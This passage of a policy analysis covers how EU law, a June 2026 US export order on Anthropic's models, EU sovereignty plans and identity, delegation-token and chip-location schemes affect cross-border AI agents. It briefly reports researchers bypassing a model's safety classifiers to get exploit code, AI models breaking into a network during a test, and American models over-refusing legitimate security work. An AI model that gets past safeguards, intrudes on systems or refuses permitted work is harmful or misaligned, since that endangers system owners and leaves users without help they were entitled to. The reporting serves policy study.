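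Jones also describes a "many hands" problem. The model company, the developer, the employer and the tool's operator each see part of what happened, but none sees the agent's decisions, the data flows and compliance together. Donnelly quotes Jones as calling the framework "structurally inadequate" for agents that call other companies' tools across borders. CERRE observes more mildly that real AI supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act.

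*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, criticizes the Act on different grounds. Their summary in Tech Policy Press, *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents*, concludes that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice on five kinds of problem, starting with performance. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which can only be measured against a correct answer. There is a correct answer when a system reads dates off a CV, but not when it shortlists five people from 300 applicants, and an agent could reach an equally defensible shortlist through a different series of tool calls each time. The Act's requirement of robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change or something goes wrong, fits agents better.

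Their paper also examines how the Act divides supervision among authorities, how far it relies on companies to regulate themselves, and how few resources governments have given it. These issues matter for the Paris agent because the developer assesses its own system. Unless a regulator asks to see the catalogue, people outside the company may never check whether the suppliers in it have signed anything.

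### The replies

The European Commission says the AI Act already covers agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked it to clarify this, warning that the definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do on their own (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient, though it calls its views on regulating agents preliminary.

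The Commission is right that the definition covers agents. It includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose output can influence "physical or virtual environments", and Donnelly notes that it also includes systems with implicit objectives. An employer who tells an agent to find the best candidate leaves it to work out most of the objective. Osmond and Jego object that legal definitions treat autonomy as a matter of degree and miss the loop that makes a system an agent. That may be a fair criticism of how the definition describes agents, but it can still be broad enough to cover them.

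Jones's complaint is about the duties that follow from coverage, so showing that the law covers the agent does not answer it. Donnelly largely concedes this. Technical standards and Commission guidance could settle when a tool call is a substantial modification and how humans should oversee a fast agent. But Donnelly thinks the division between providers and deployers cannot accommodate a tool company that does not know it is part of an agent, and that replacing a single assessment with a continuous one would require new legislation.

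A better reply is that someone always remains responsible. Whichever tool the agent picks, the employer is the controller and deployer and the developer is the provider, and neither can avoid responsibility by telling a regulator that the software made the choice. Jones is right that knowledge is scattered, but the employer can be held liable for sending a portfolio to a platform without a contract even if no single company knows everything.

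As Jones observes, the laws assume known suppliers, but they also require them. When the agent sends an applicant's work to an unknown platform in Singapore, the employer breaks an existing GDPR rule. From December 2027, the developer of a new system will probably be breaking the AI Act too. Together the two laws come close to forbidding agents from choosing tools freely for high-risk work with personal data. A company can comply by limiting its agent to approved tools, as the AEPD and *AI Agents Under EU Law* both accept.

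Jones's argument is strongest when an approved tool has an agent that uses other tools. The developer can vet the Singapore platform, sign the clauses and add it to the list, but the platform's agent may then choose from a catalogue of 10,000 tools that the developer has never seen. The contract can forbid this, but the developer would learn of a breach only if the platform reported it or an auditor happened to find it.

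Part of the timing problem also remains. A whitelist acts before the call, so it can prevent mistakes that a regulator could only punish, but it does nothing if the developer never sets one up. French authorities would probably discover a missing whitelist through a complaint, but a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that a company in Singapore was involved.

### What an approved list costs

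The cost of vetting suppliers depends mostly on how varied the agent's work is. Suppose vetting one supplier takes ten hours, including the contract and the assessment of foreign law, at 100 euros an hour. Vetting a catalogue of 10,000 tools would then cost 10 million euros. A hiring agent needs only a few kinds of service, perhaps four apart from the model, and vetting three suppliers for each would cost 12,000 euros. The company would also have to repeat part of the work every year.

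A short list of approved testing platforms may even improve hiring. If the agent sends one applicant to a test in Singapore and the next to a test in India, the employer cannot fairly compare their scores, and a rejected applicant could reasonably complain of unequal treatment. The agent should also make fewer mistakes with fewer tools to choose from. But when no approved platform can test an unusual skill, such as glassblowing or translation from Basque, a recruiter has to arrange an assessment by hand.

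A general assistant loses more, because it may need a Portuguese land registry one day and a database of ship movements the next. To estimate the loss roughly, suppose there are 10,000 tools and the second most used is used half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, a pattern common for websites and words. The 50 most used tools would then account for about 46 percent of all use and cost 50,000 euros to vet. The top 500 would account for about 69 percent and cost 500,000 euros. The agent could often use an approved tool instead of the missing one, so it would fail less often than these figures imply, but the last third of requests would be very expensive to cover.

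Companies can reduce that cost by vetting the kinds of data an agent sends as well as the suppliers that receive it. An agent that looks up tide tables sends no personal data, so the GDPR places few limits on which tide service it uses, and the work is not high-risk under the AI Act. The developer could allow an open catalogue for such requests and require an approved recipient whenever a request contains information about a person. The software would sometimes misclassify requests, particularly those in free text, because a question about a tide may mention who is sailing. The AEPD also suggests using agents to check suppliers' terms and detect changes, which would reduce the cost of those ten hours, though someone would still be responsible for the result.

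A list favors large suppliers, because a developer would rather vet one company that offers thirty services than a separate company for each. A small skills platform in Singapore may never get its ten hours, even if it is better at testing designers.

To control who the platform passes work to, the developer would have to ask the platform to keep an approved list as well and to announce any change. A platform with thousands of customers around the world is unlikely to do that for one French developer. The developer could then look for a platform that does all its own work, or accept a promise it has no practical way to check.

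## The June 2026 United States order on Anthropic's models

A government order can suddenly cut a developer off from a supplier it has vetted. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers around the world lost access within hours, although Commerce had sent the order only to Anthropic, in San Francisco.

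### What the letter required

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems (classifiers) that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by an American law firm, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

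Accounts differ on whom the order covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter used the term "foreign person", which excludes foreigners who are lawful permanent residents of the United States but includes companies incorporated abroad, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under that term, a French engineer in San Francisco with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while the hiring agent's developer in Paris could not.

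The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. It later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

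The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested the technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other companies could check it. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. The government's standards were still secret in August, when five U.S. senators asked for them (U.S. Senate, 2026).

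### Why Commerce withdrew it

On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Four days later he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1. S&P Global (2026) later described the restriction as only partially reversed, which matches the first letter but not the second.

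Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce said it could bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms are secret and that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the requirement back.

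### From chips to access

American export controls mostly concern things that cross a border. The Commerce Department keeps a list of items, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them, that companies need a license to send to certain countries. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter requiring a license for particular sales. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, about particular customers in China that might be involved in weapons programs. The letter to Anthropic used the same method but covered customers everywhere.

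The controls also apply to technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an American company gives such information to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. This "deemed export" rule is why the June order could affect Anthropic's own staff.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to control access by every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

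A hosted model is awkward to control as an export because it stays in the country while customers send text to an American server and get text back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Dangerous answers might count as technology if they contain what someone needs to build a controlled hacking tool. Commerce would then have to say which tools it meant, but the letter named only the models. The third and broadest possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export.

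Commerce's past opinions are the main argument against that last reading. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives evidently thought the law had a gap, since in January 2026 it passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access.

Commerce's best argument is that access to a model can give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Commerce seems to have the weaker case. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but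 Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never rule on it.

The legal doubts made no practical difference to customers. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, because the penalties were criminal and its offices and staff were in the United States. European regulators, by contrast, have spent four years trying to collect fines from Clearview AI.

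### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It provided for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. It also said that nothing in the section on the framework authorized mandatory licensing.

On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The company had planned an open release. The administration approved one by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

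The Center, a think tank critical of Trump, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, came close to confirming this before Congress in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". Coming forward did not protect Anthropic, which had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

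Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. A developer in Paris therefore cannot find out what tests an American model must pass or whether a model it relies on is at risk. The senators asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off allied users in future.

### What happens further along the chain

Companies that used Fable 5 dealt with its loss in different ways. GitHub (2026) suspended it in its Copilot programming assistant on June 12 and kept Anthropic's older models. The software company Cosmic automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. The agents kept working, but after Fable 5 returned they stayed on Opus 4.8 until a customer switched them back. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a less reliable account, says that tasks under way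 began failing, while new requests quietly went to Opus 4.8.

Few customers had probably planned for this, since AWS's page for Claude Fable 5 gives June 9, 2027 as the earliest date for retiring the model. AWS also advertises it for tasks that last several days and involve sub-agents, which are the hardest to stop halfway. If the Paris agent had sent a passport scan to London and failed before recording the result, a restarted agent might send the scan again.

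A developer is more likely to notice a failure than a substitution. Suppose the Paris agent has assessed 150 of 300 applicants when another model takes over. The two halves are then scored by different models, so differences between the scores may reflect the models as much as the applicants. If the replacement comes from a different company, that company also receives the CVs, so under the GDPR it needs a contract and the employer's authorization beforehand. The developer could prepare by testing the replacement and putting its supplier on the approved list in advance. But it doesn't control which model the Singapore platform uses, and the platform could change models and keep returning scores in the same format.

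A request can also go to a different model without any order. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic now notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The CV of an applicant who tests companies' defenses against hackers could plausibly trigger such a block.

A nationality rule is also hard to apply when one company passes work to another. Suppose the American personality test company had used Fable 5 to score the answers from Paris. Anthropic would have seen an American customer, not a "foreign person". But the answers came from people in France, and the score would have gone to a French employer. If a foreigner who receives a model's output counts as having access to the model, the test company would have needed a license. On a narrower reading, any foreign company could have bought the same results through an American one. Anthropic avoided the question by shutting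 the models down.

Whether a backup helps depends on which company the next order covers.

| Backup model | Available during the June order? | What could still remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same company | Yes | An order covering all the company's models |
| A model from another American company | Yes, though GPT-5.6 was limited | A general American control on access |
| An open model on an American cloud | Yes | An order to the cloud provider |
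| An open model on the developer's own server in France | Yes | A French or EU order, or a hardware failure |

The law firm Spencer Fane points out that many contracts give credits for short outages and allow termination after long ones, but provide neither for an 18-day suspension. The firm recommends terms on notice, reduced fees and help with moving to another model. Such terms determine who pays for the interruption, but a supplier cannot promise to break an American order.

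### Europe's four levels

The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News. On July 7 it published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) quotes its warning that others can "suddenly switch off" the systems Europe uses. The plan promises contingency measures for when a company or a foreign authority withdraws a model. It came with no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

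On June 3, nine days before the American order, the Commission proposed a law on technological dependence, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The proposal sorts cloud services into four levels of assurance.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an establishment in the EU and stores and processes customers' data there |
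| 2 | The provider also demonstrates independence from non-EU countries and discloses its software supply chain |
| 3 | Europeans own and control the provider, and some staff must meet citizenship rules, though the Commission can recognize certain other countries |
| 4 | No exception for other countries, a high-level security certificate, and no foreign control over any software component |

Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes the first three levels, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the fourth. Member states would assess the risks of their public services and decide which level each needs. Private companies could keep buying whatever they liked, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The employer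 in Paris would be unaffected, but a public hospital hiring nurses with the same agent might need a different supplier. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text before it becomes law.

### Would European ownership have helped?

The case for ownership rules is that location and contracts don't protect a customer whose provider has to obey the US government. Anthropic's compliance in June, against its own stated judgment, is good evidence of this. The Commerce Department could not give the same order to a French company about a model that company had built itself. Europe can also change ownership without American consent. Public contracts at the higher levels would give European providers the steady customers they need if Europe is to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, as the Commission hopes.

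The main objection is that owning the data center doesn't mean owning the model. A French-owned cloud that resold Fable 5 would also have lost it on June 12. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* notes that European services may also depend on American chips, software and updates, and that the rules could cost billions of euros for an uncertain return. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, a critique by the law firm CMS, calls ownership and jurisdiction "blunt" ways to measure the risk. Ballesteros and Lundblad add that buying less capable or less secure European systems would weaken Europe.

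The first three levels seem better suited to keeping data from foreign governments than to keeping a model running. If no American company can open a file, an American warrant is much less useful. To keep a model running, a public service needs a copy it can run itself, or a tested replacement from elsewhere. The fourth level might achieve this by excluding foreign control of the software, but it might also exclude the best models. It would be cheaper to require important public services to prove once a year that they can switch models.

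Building a leading European model would also solve the problem. In its action plan, the Commission estimates the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private. Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe can supply the necessary cheap power, fast permits and high salaries, and argue that regulation cannot replace them.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

An order like this cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek's R1. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. In June four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether such models already had the Fable 5 ability that worried him. Anthropic's testing suggests that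 at least one, Kimi K2.7, did.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. An article in Lawfare reports that they grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. This overstates their share of the whole market, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the figure is a fair sign of what happens when switching models is easy, as it is for OpenRouter's customers and for agents.

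In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report involved only routine defensive work, so Kimi K2.7's result doesn't show that it equals Mythos 5. The company also says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

An order against an American supplier can therefore gain some months, which may be useful if defenders spend them fixing their software. Selected organizations got Mythos 5 first for that purpose, but they also lost access to it for two weeks.

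In their letter, the senators also fear that unpredictable orders will push allies toward Chinese systems, with risks of censorship and spying. After June 12, the share price of a Chinese AI company under American export restrictions roughly doubled. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test in July, the victim investigated with a Chinese model because the American ones refused too many of the victim's requests. Running a Chinese model's weights on a European server prevents its maker from seeing the data, but it doesn't remove any bias the model learned in training.

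Open weights also give developers less independence than they appear to. The largest models need many expensive chips, so most developers use them through a cloud provider, which has to obey its own government. The US government could not recall Kimi K2.7, but it could probably stop American cloud providers from offering it. Kimi's users also depend on Moonshot, and on the Chinese government, for the next model.

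### Supplier states and user states

The June order shows how countries that are home to leading suppliers differ from those that only use their products. A country that only uses the products can forbid a local company to use a model, but it cannot make a foreign company provide one. A supplier's home country can cut off users anywhere without dealing with their governments.

The United States is the strongest supplier state, but its power is crude. Commerce could stop every agent that used Fable 5, but it could not have used the order to find out what any of them was doing or to make the Singapore platform delete an applicant's work. Each order also gives foreign customers a reason to find a substitute, so the power probably weakens with use.

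The EU is mostly a user of models, though a very large one. The Commission can fine American model companies that break the AI Act's rules, and national regulators can fine the employers that use their models. Ballesteros and Lundblad point out that a big market gives Europe influence over companies that want to keep its customers, but much less over a government acting on security grounds. Europe does have some leverage as a supplier, since chipmakers everywhere need Dutch lithography machines. But withholding new machines would take months or years to hurt the United States, while access to a hosted model can be cut off in an evening.

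China also supplies models to other countries. It could order DeepSeek or Moonshot to cut off foreign users of their hosted services, but it can't cut off access to models whose weights they have already published. Those models do, however, make other countries less dependent on the United States. China's data export rules already limit calls from China to foreign models, so an American order matters less there than in Europe.

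Countries with no leading developer and a small market have the fewest options, but they can still regulate the companies that use agents. India's central bank controls card companies through their licenses, and a financial regulator in Singapore or Brazil could use the same power to require a working backup for every important model. It might ask each bank to run its agents for 18 days without their usual model to see which tasks fail.

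## Proposals to verify an agent's identity and location

A regulator can require a bank to keep a backup model, but it still has to rely on companies to tell it where the bank's agents send data. Engineers and governments have proposed ways to include such information in the delegation chain itself, by identifying the person behind an agent, recording what that person allowed it to do, or showing where a computation ran.

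### China's identity system for agents

Most companies that sell identity systems for agents tie each agent to a named person or firm and reveal the name to a platform, the agent's trading partners or the public. China has built a national system that tells a service that someone verified stands behind an agent but withholds the name. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who include the system's architect and staff of the bodies that run it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The paper appeared in July, before a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it has no data on how the system performs in use.

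They call the mechanism split-knowledge binding. Suppose a shopkeeper in Chengdu wants an agent to order her stock.

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center, an institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies her identity, partly with a face check.
2. The ministry tells the center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her. It would give any other organization a different number, so two organizations cannot use the numbers to match their records. The center never learns her name.
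3. She installs the center's connector on her own computer or cloud account. Her agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key, and registers the public key with the center.
4. The center issues a credential that links the agent's key to a verified person. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.

When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on this credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it. If the agent later defrauds a supplier, a legal authority can order the center to hand over the reference number for that agent, then order the ministry to say whose number it is. The authority needs both orders because the center doesn't know the shopkeeper's name and the ministry doesn't know which agents are hers.

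A thief who broke into either body would therefore get only half of the link, and the services have no name to sell or leak. The protection is much weaker against the state, because both bodies belong to it. He and colleagues concede that only law and procedure stop officials from demanding both halves. Nobody notifies the person being traced. No overseer can currently check a whole trace, because each body logs only its own step.

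Tracing an agent also may not lead to the person responsible. The ministry checks each person once, and that person can then link any number of agents, so a fraudster could pay someone else to pass the check. Sub-agents that share their parent's connector share its key, so a trace cannot show which of them acted. The supplier who lost money cannot look up the owner and has to persuade the authorities to do it.

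China also published seven national standards for AI agents in June 2026. They cover how agents identify themselves, find one another and call tools, among other subjects (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The "digital ID cards" described in Cao (2026), *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, are part of this separate effort to make agents work together.

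### Why these identities stop at the border

He and colleagues compare an agent's identity to a Chinese national ID card, which is not a travel document. A French company could check the cryptography in a Chinese agent's proof, but it would have to trust the center that issued the credential. If something went wrong, a French prosecutor could not compel the Chinese ministry to name the agent's owner. Countries would need to agree to recognize each other's identities or adopt a system that belongs to none of them. Neither exists for agents. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that trade between agents will split between these two groups of countries.

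Europe's approach gives users more control. EU member states are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and the holder decides what to reveal each time. He and colleagues object that a holder can choose to reveal nothing, which leaves the authorities no built-in way to trace an agent. But the EU has shown that mutual recognition can work. Since 2018 its members have had to accept one another's officially notified electronic IDs for public services. They also share a court that can settle disputes about these IDs, whereas France and China do not.

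*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes identities that stay attached to an agent wherever it runs and that nobody can transfer. This would stop an operator from abandoning an agent with a bad record and starting the same software under a new name. The paper points to shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity by radio as they move between countries. But a ship costs millions and must eventually enter a port, whereas an operator can copy an agent for almost nothing. A permanent identity would matter only if the services that agents need refused to deal with agents without one.

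### Credentials that narrow at each handover

An agent's identity doesn't show what the person behind it allowed it to do. *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world* (Précsényi, 2026), a presentation published by the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the missing document that would show this a "Digital Power of Attorney". The presentation lists seven related standards efforts, including work by the internet's main engineering body and the US standards agency.

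The two protocols that agents commonly use, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), do not require an operator to give the country where the work will run or the legal person responsible for it. MCP has an optional login system for tools, which can show that the last agent in a chain had permission to use a tool, but not who gave the first agent the task. A2A has each agent publish a card describing itself. The card can name the organization behind the agent, but that organization writes the card.

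Even the optional checks are often missing. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none with authentication. Such scans mostly find servers open to anyone, so the share of all servers without authentication is probably lower.

Prakash proposes that agents carry a signed token that grows with each handover. Whoever starts the task signs the first block, which sets what the agents may do, how much they may spend, how many times they may pass the task on, and when permission ends. Each agent that delegates adds a block signed with its own key. The block must state the purpose of the handover, and it can narrow the permissions the agent received but not widen them.

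If the companies in the Paris chain adopted this scheme, a token for one applicant might look like this.

| Who signs | Who receives the task | What the block allows | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's system | The hiring agent | Identity check, coding test, design test, salary lookup | 5 euros |
| The hiring agent | The skills platform's agent in Singapore | Coding test, design test | 1 euro |
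| The skills platform's agent | A sub-agent that marks code | Coding test | 20 cents |

If the sub-agent presented this token to the Swiss salary tool, the tool would reject the request because the hiring agent had already dropped that permission. The tool could check this itself with the public keys the companies publish on their websites. When the work is done, the last agent can add a signed block recording the result and its cost.

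In a test with a Google model, the scheme added about 2 milliseconds to a task that took 2.7 seconds. It blocked all 600 simulated attacks, while ordinary signed tokens blocked 400. The other 200 attacks broke rules that only the new scheme has, such as the limit on handovers, so the comparison slightly overstates the scheme's advantage.

The spending limit applies to each token separately. The platform could give ten sub-agents a euro each, and the software running the agents would have to track the total. The final report comes from the agent that did the work, so by default it proves only what that agent claimed.

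The more serious gap is that a token controls access to services that require it, but not what a company does with data it already has. Once the Singapore platform has the applicant's portfolio, it can send the file to another company through its own account without adding a block to the token. Even if the employer had limited handovers to one, the token would not show that the platform had broken the limit.

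None of the fields Prakash describes records a country. A developer could probably add one, since the scheme already allows rules such as accepting only agents from certain internet domains. But the platform would fill in its own country, so the French developer would again have to trust the platform. The token also identifies the employer by a web domain, which is a good starting point for finding a legal person but not proof of one.

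*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token meant to identify the human who authorized the task. The token records that person's instruction in ordinary language and gains an entry at each handover, so an auditor can later see who approved what. It does not stop an agent from exceeding the instruction. In the first version, the token issuer's key signs every entry, so the Singapore platform could not sign for its own handover.

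Naming a person in the token also creates a privacy problem. The token isn't encrypted, and if it named a recruiter in Paris, sending it to Singapore would transfer the recruiter's personal data. Dalugoda recommends using a code instead of a name. A French regulator could then order the employer to say whose code it was, but a regulator in Singapore would have to ask France.

Few agents carry anything like this yet. Dalugoda cites a 2025 survey in which one of 30 deployed agents signed its requests cryptographically. Payment companies have gone further, probably because somebody loses money when a customer denies approving a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a customer's signed approval to the contents of a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants verify agents.

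Signatures also don't show whether the first permission was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some schemes rely on a model to choose the permissions, while cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding them. If the hiring agent's model unnecessarily included the applicant's salary history in the permissions for a coding test, every later block could be valid and the applicant would still have lost some privacy.

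Blycha and colleagues would add an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person. They want companies to admit only registered agents. The registry would show who is responsible for an agent more directly than a web domain does, provided the companies behind the foreign tools register too.

### Where the computation ran

The signed reports from confidential computing chips don't show where the chips are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) adds location by timing how long a machine takes to answer messages sent from known places.

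Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a machine's reply arrives *t* milliseconds after a query is sent, the machine can be at most 100 × *t* kilometers from the sender. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds therefore puts it within 79 kilometers. Measurements from several places narrow the area further, because the machine must be within the calculated distance of each.

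A fast reply proves that a machine is near the measuring point, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because anyone can delay a reply. An operator could therefore hide a machine's location by answering slowly or not at all. An operator that wanted to show its machine was in France could do so convincingly if there were a trusted measuring point nearby.

Precision depends mostly on having enough such points. Alpay and Alpay rented a machine with a recent Nvidia chip and timed it from 169 devices around the world. After discarding one device that reported a physically impossible time, they placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the data center its provider had claimed and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed a second machine, which had fewer devices nearby, within 270 kilometers. In a different test, they timed messages from a machine said to be in Sofia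 to 30 distant points and could not rule out Reykjavik.

A margin of 44 kilometers would be small enough to identify the country of a data center in the middle of France, but not for the skills platform, because many data centers serving Singapore are just across the water in Johor, Malaysia. If the applicant's work went there, the employer would need to assess Malaysian law.

An operator could try to cheat with a relay, in which a machine in a forbidden country passes each question to a helper near Paris that answers quickly. To prevent this, the answer has to come from the chip itself. Chips with built-in keys can sign their answers. For chips without them, Alpay and Alpay use tiny differences in memory speed as a fingerprint. Their method told two chips apart perfectly, but the chips were different models, so the test did not show that it could separate two chips of the same model.

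Experts disagree somewhat on whether a cheater can make a distant chip appear nearby. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say a fast private line could do it. That works against a test that assumes ordinary internet speeds. Alpay and Alpay assume that messages travel as fast as fiber allows, which makes the test harder to fool but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. A microwave link could still be faster than they assume, since radio travels through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber.

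Hardware reports and timing together could in principle verify where a single model call runs. The developer's software would send the CV only to a chip that had signed its report and had just responded quickly enough to indicate that it was near Paris. The employer could then give a regulator good evidence of where the model processed the CV, but not of where copies went afterward. Timing TikTok's servers, for example, would not have revealed that staff in China could open the files on them.

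American concern about chip smuggling has driven this work more than privacy has. The export control agency wants to know whether chips sold to Malaysia, for example, have ended up in China. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a timing system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the measuring servers, which is small next to chipmakers' profits. Researchers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will be optional for data center owners and will reportedly come first to its newer Blackwell chips.

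The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some protection against diversion. It passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The chip industry's association called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defense law. Even if it passes, chips may not have to answer timing checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that these are one of about four options from which the Commerce Department will choose.

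*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a device could also work out its own position and prove only that it was "in an allowable area". A cloud provider could then satisfy a French customer without revealing its site. All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret, which the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors put in doubt. Anyone with a stolen key could use it to sign from a machine near Paris, making a chip elsewhere appear to be there.

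An American export agency would receive most of these answers first. For the method to help the Paris employer, the cloud companies would have to offer it to customers, and the operators in Singapore and Zurich would have to pass the results along.

### Whose law should the agent follow?

Even if every agent in a chain reported its location accurately, it would still be unclear which country's rules applied at each step. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow the law themselves, as a complement to regulating companies. Such a system has to know which law to follow, and the paper lists several candidates, including the law where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are.

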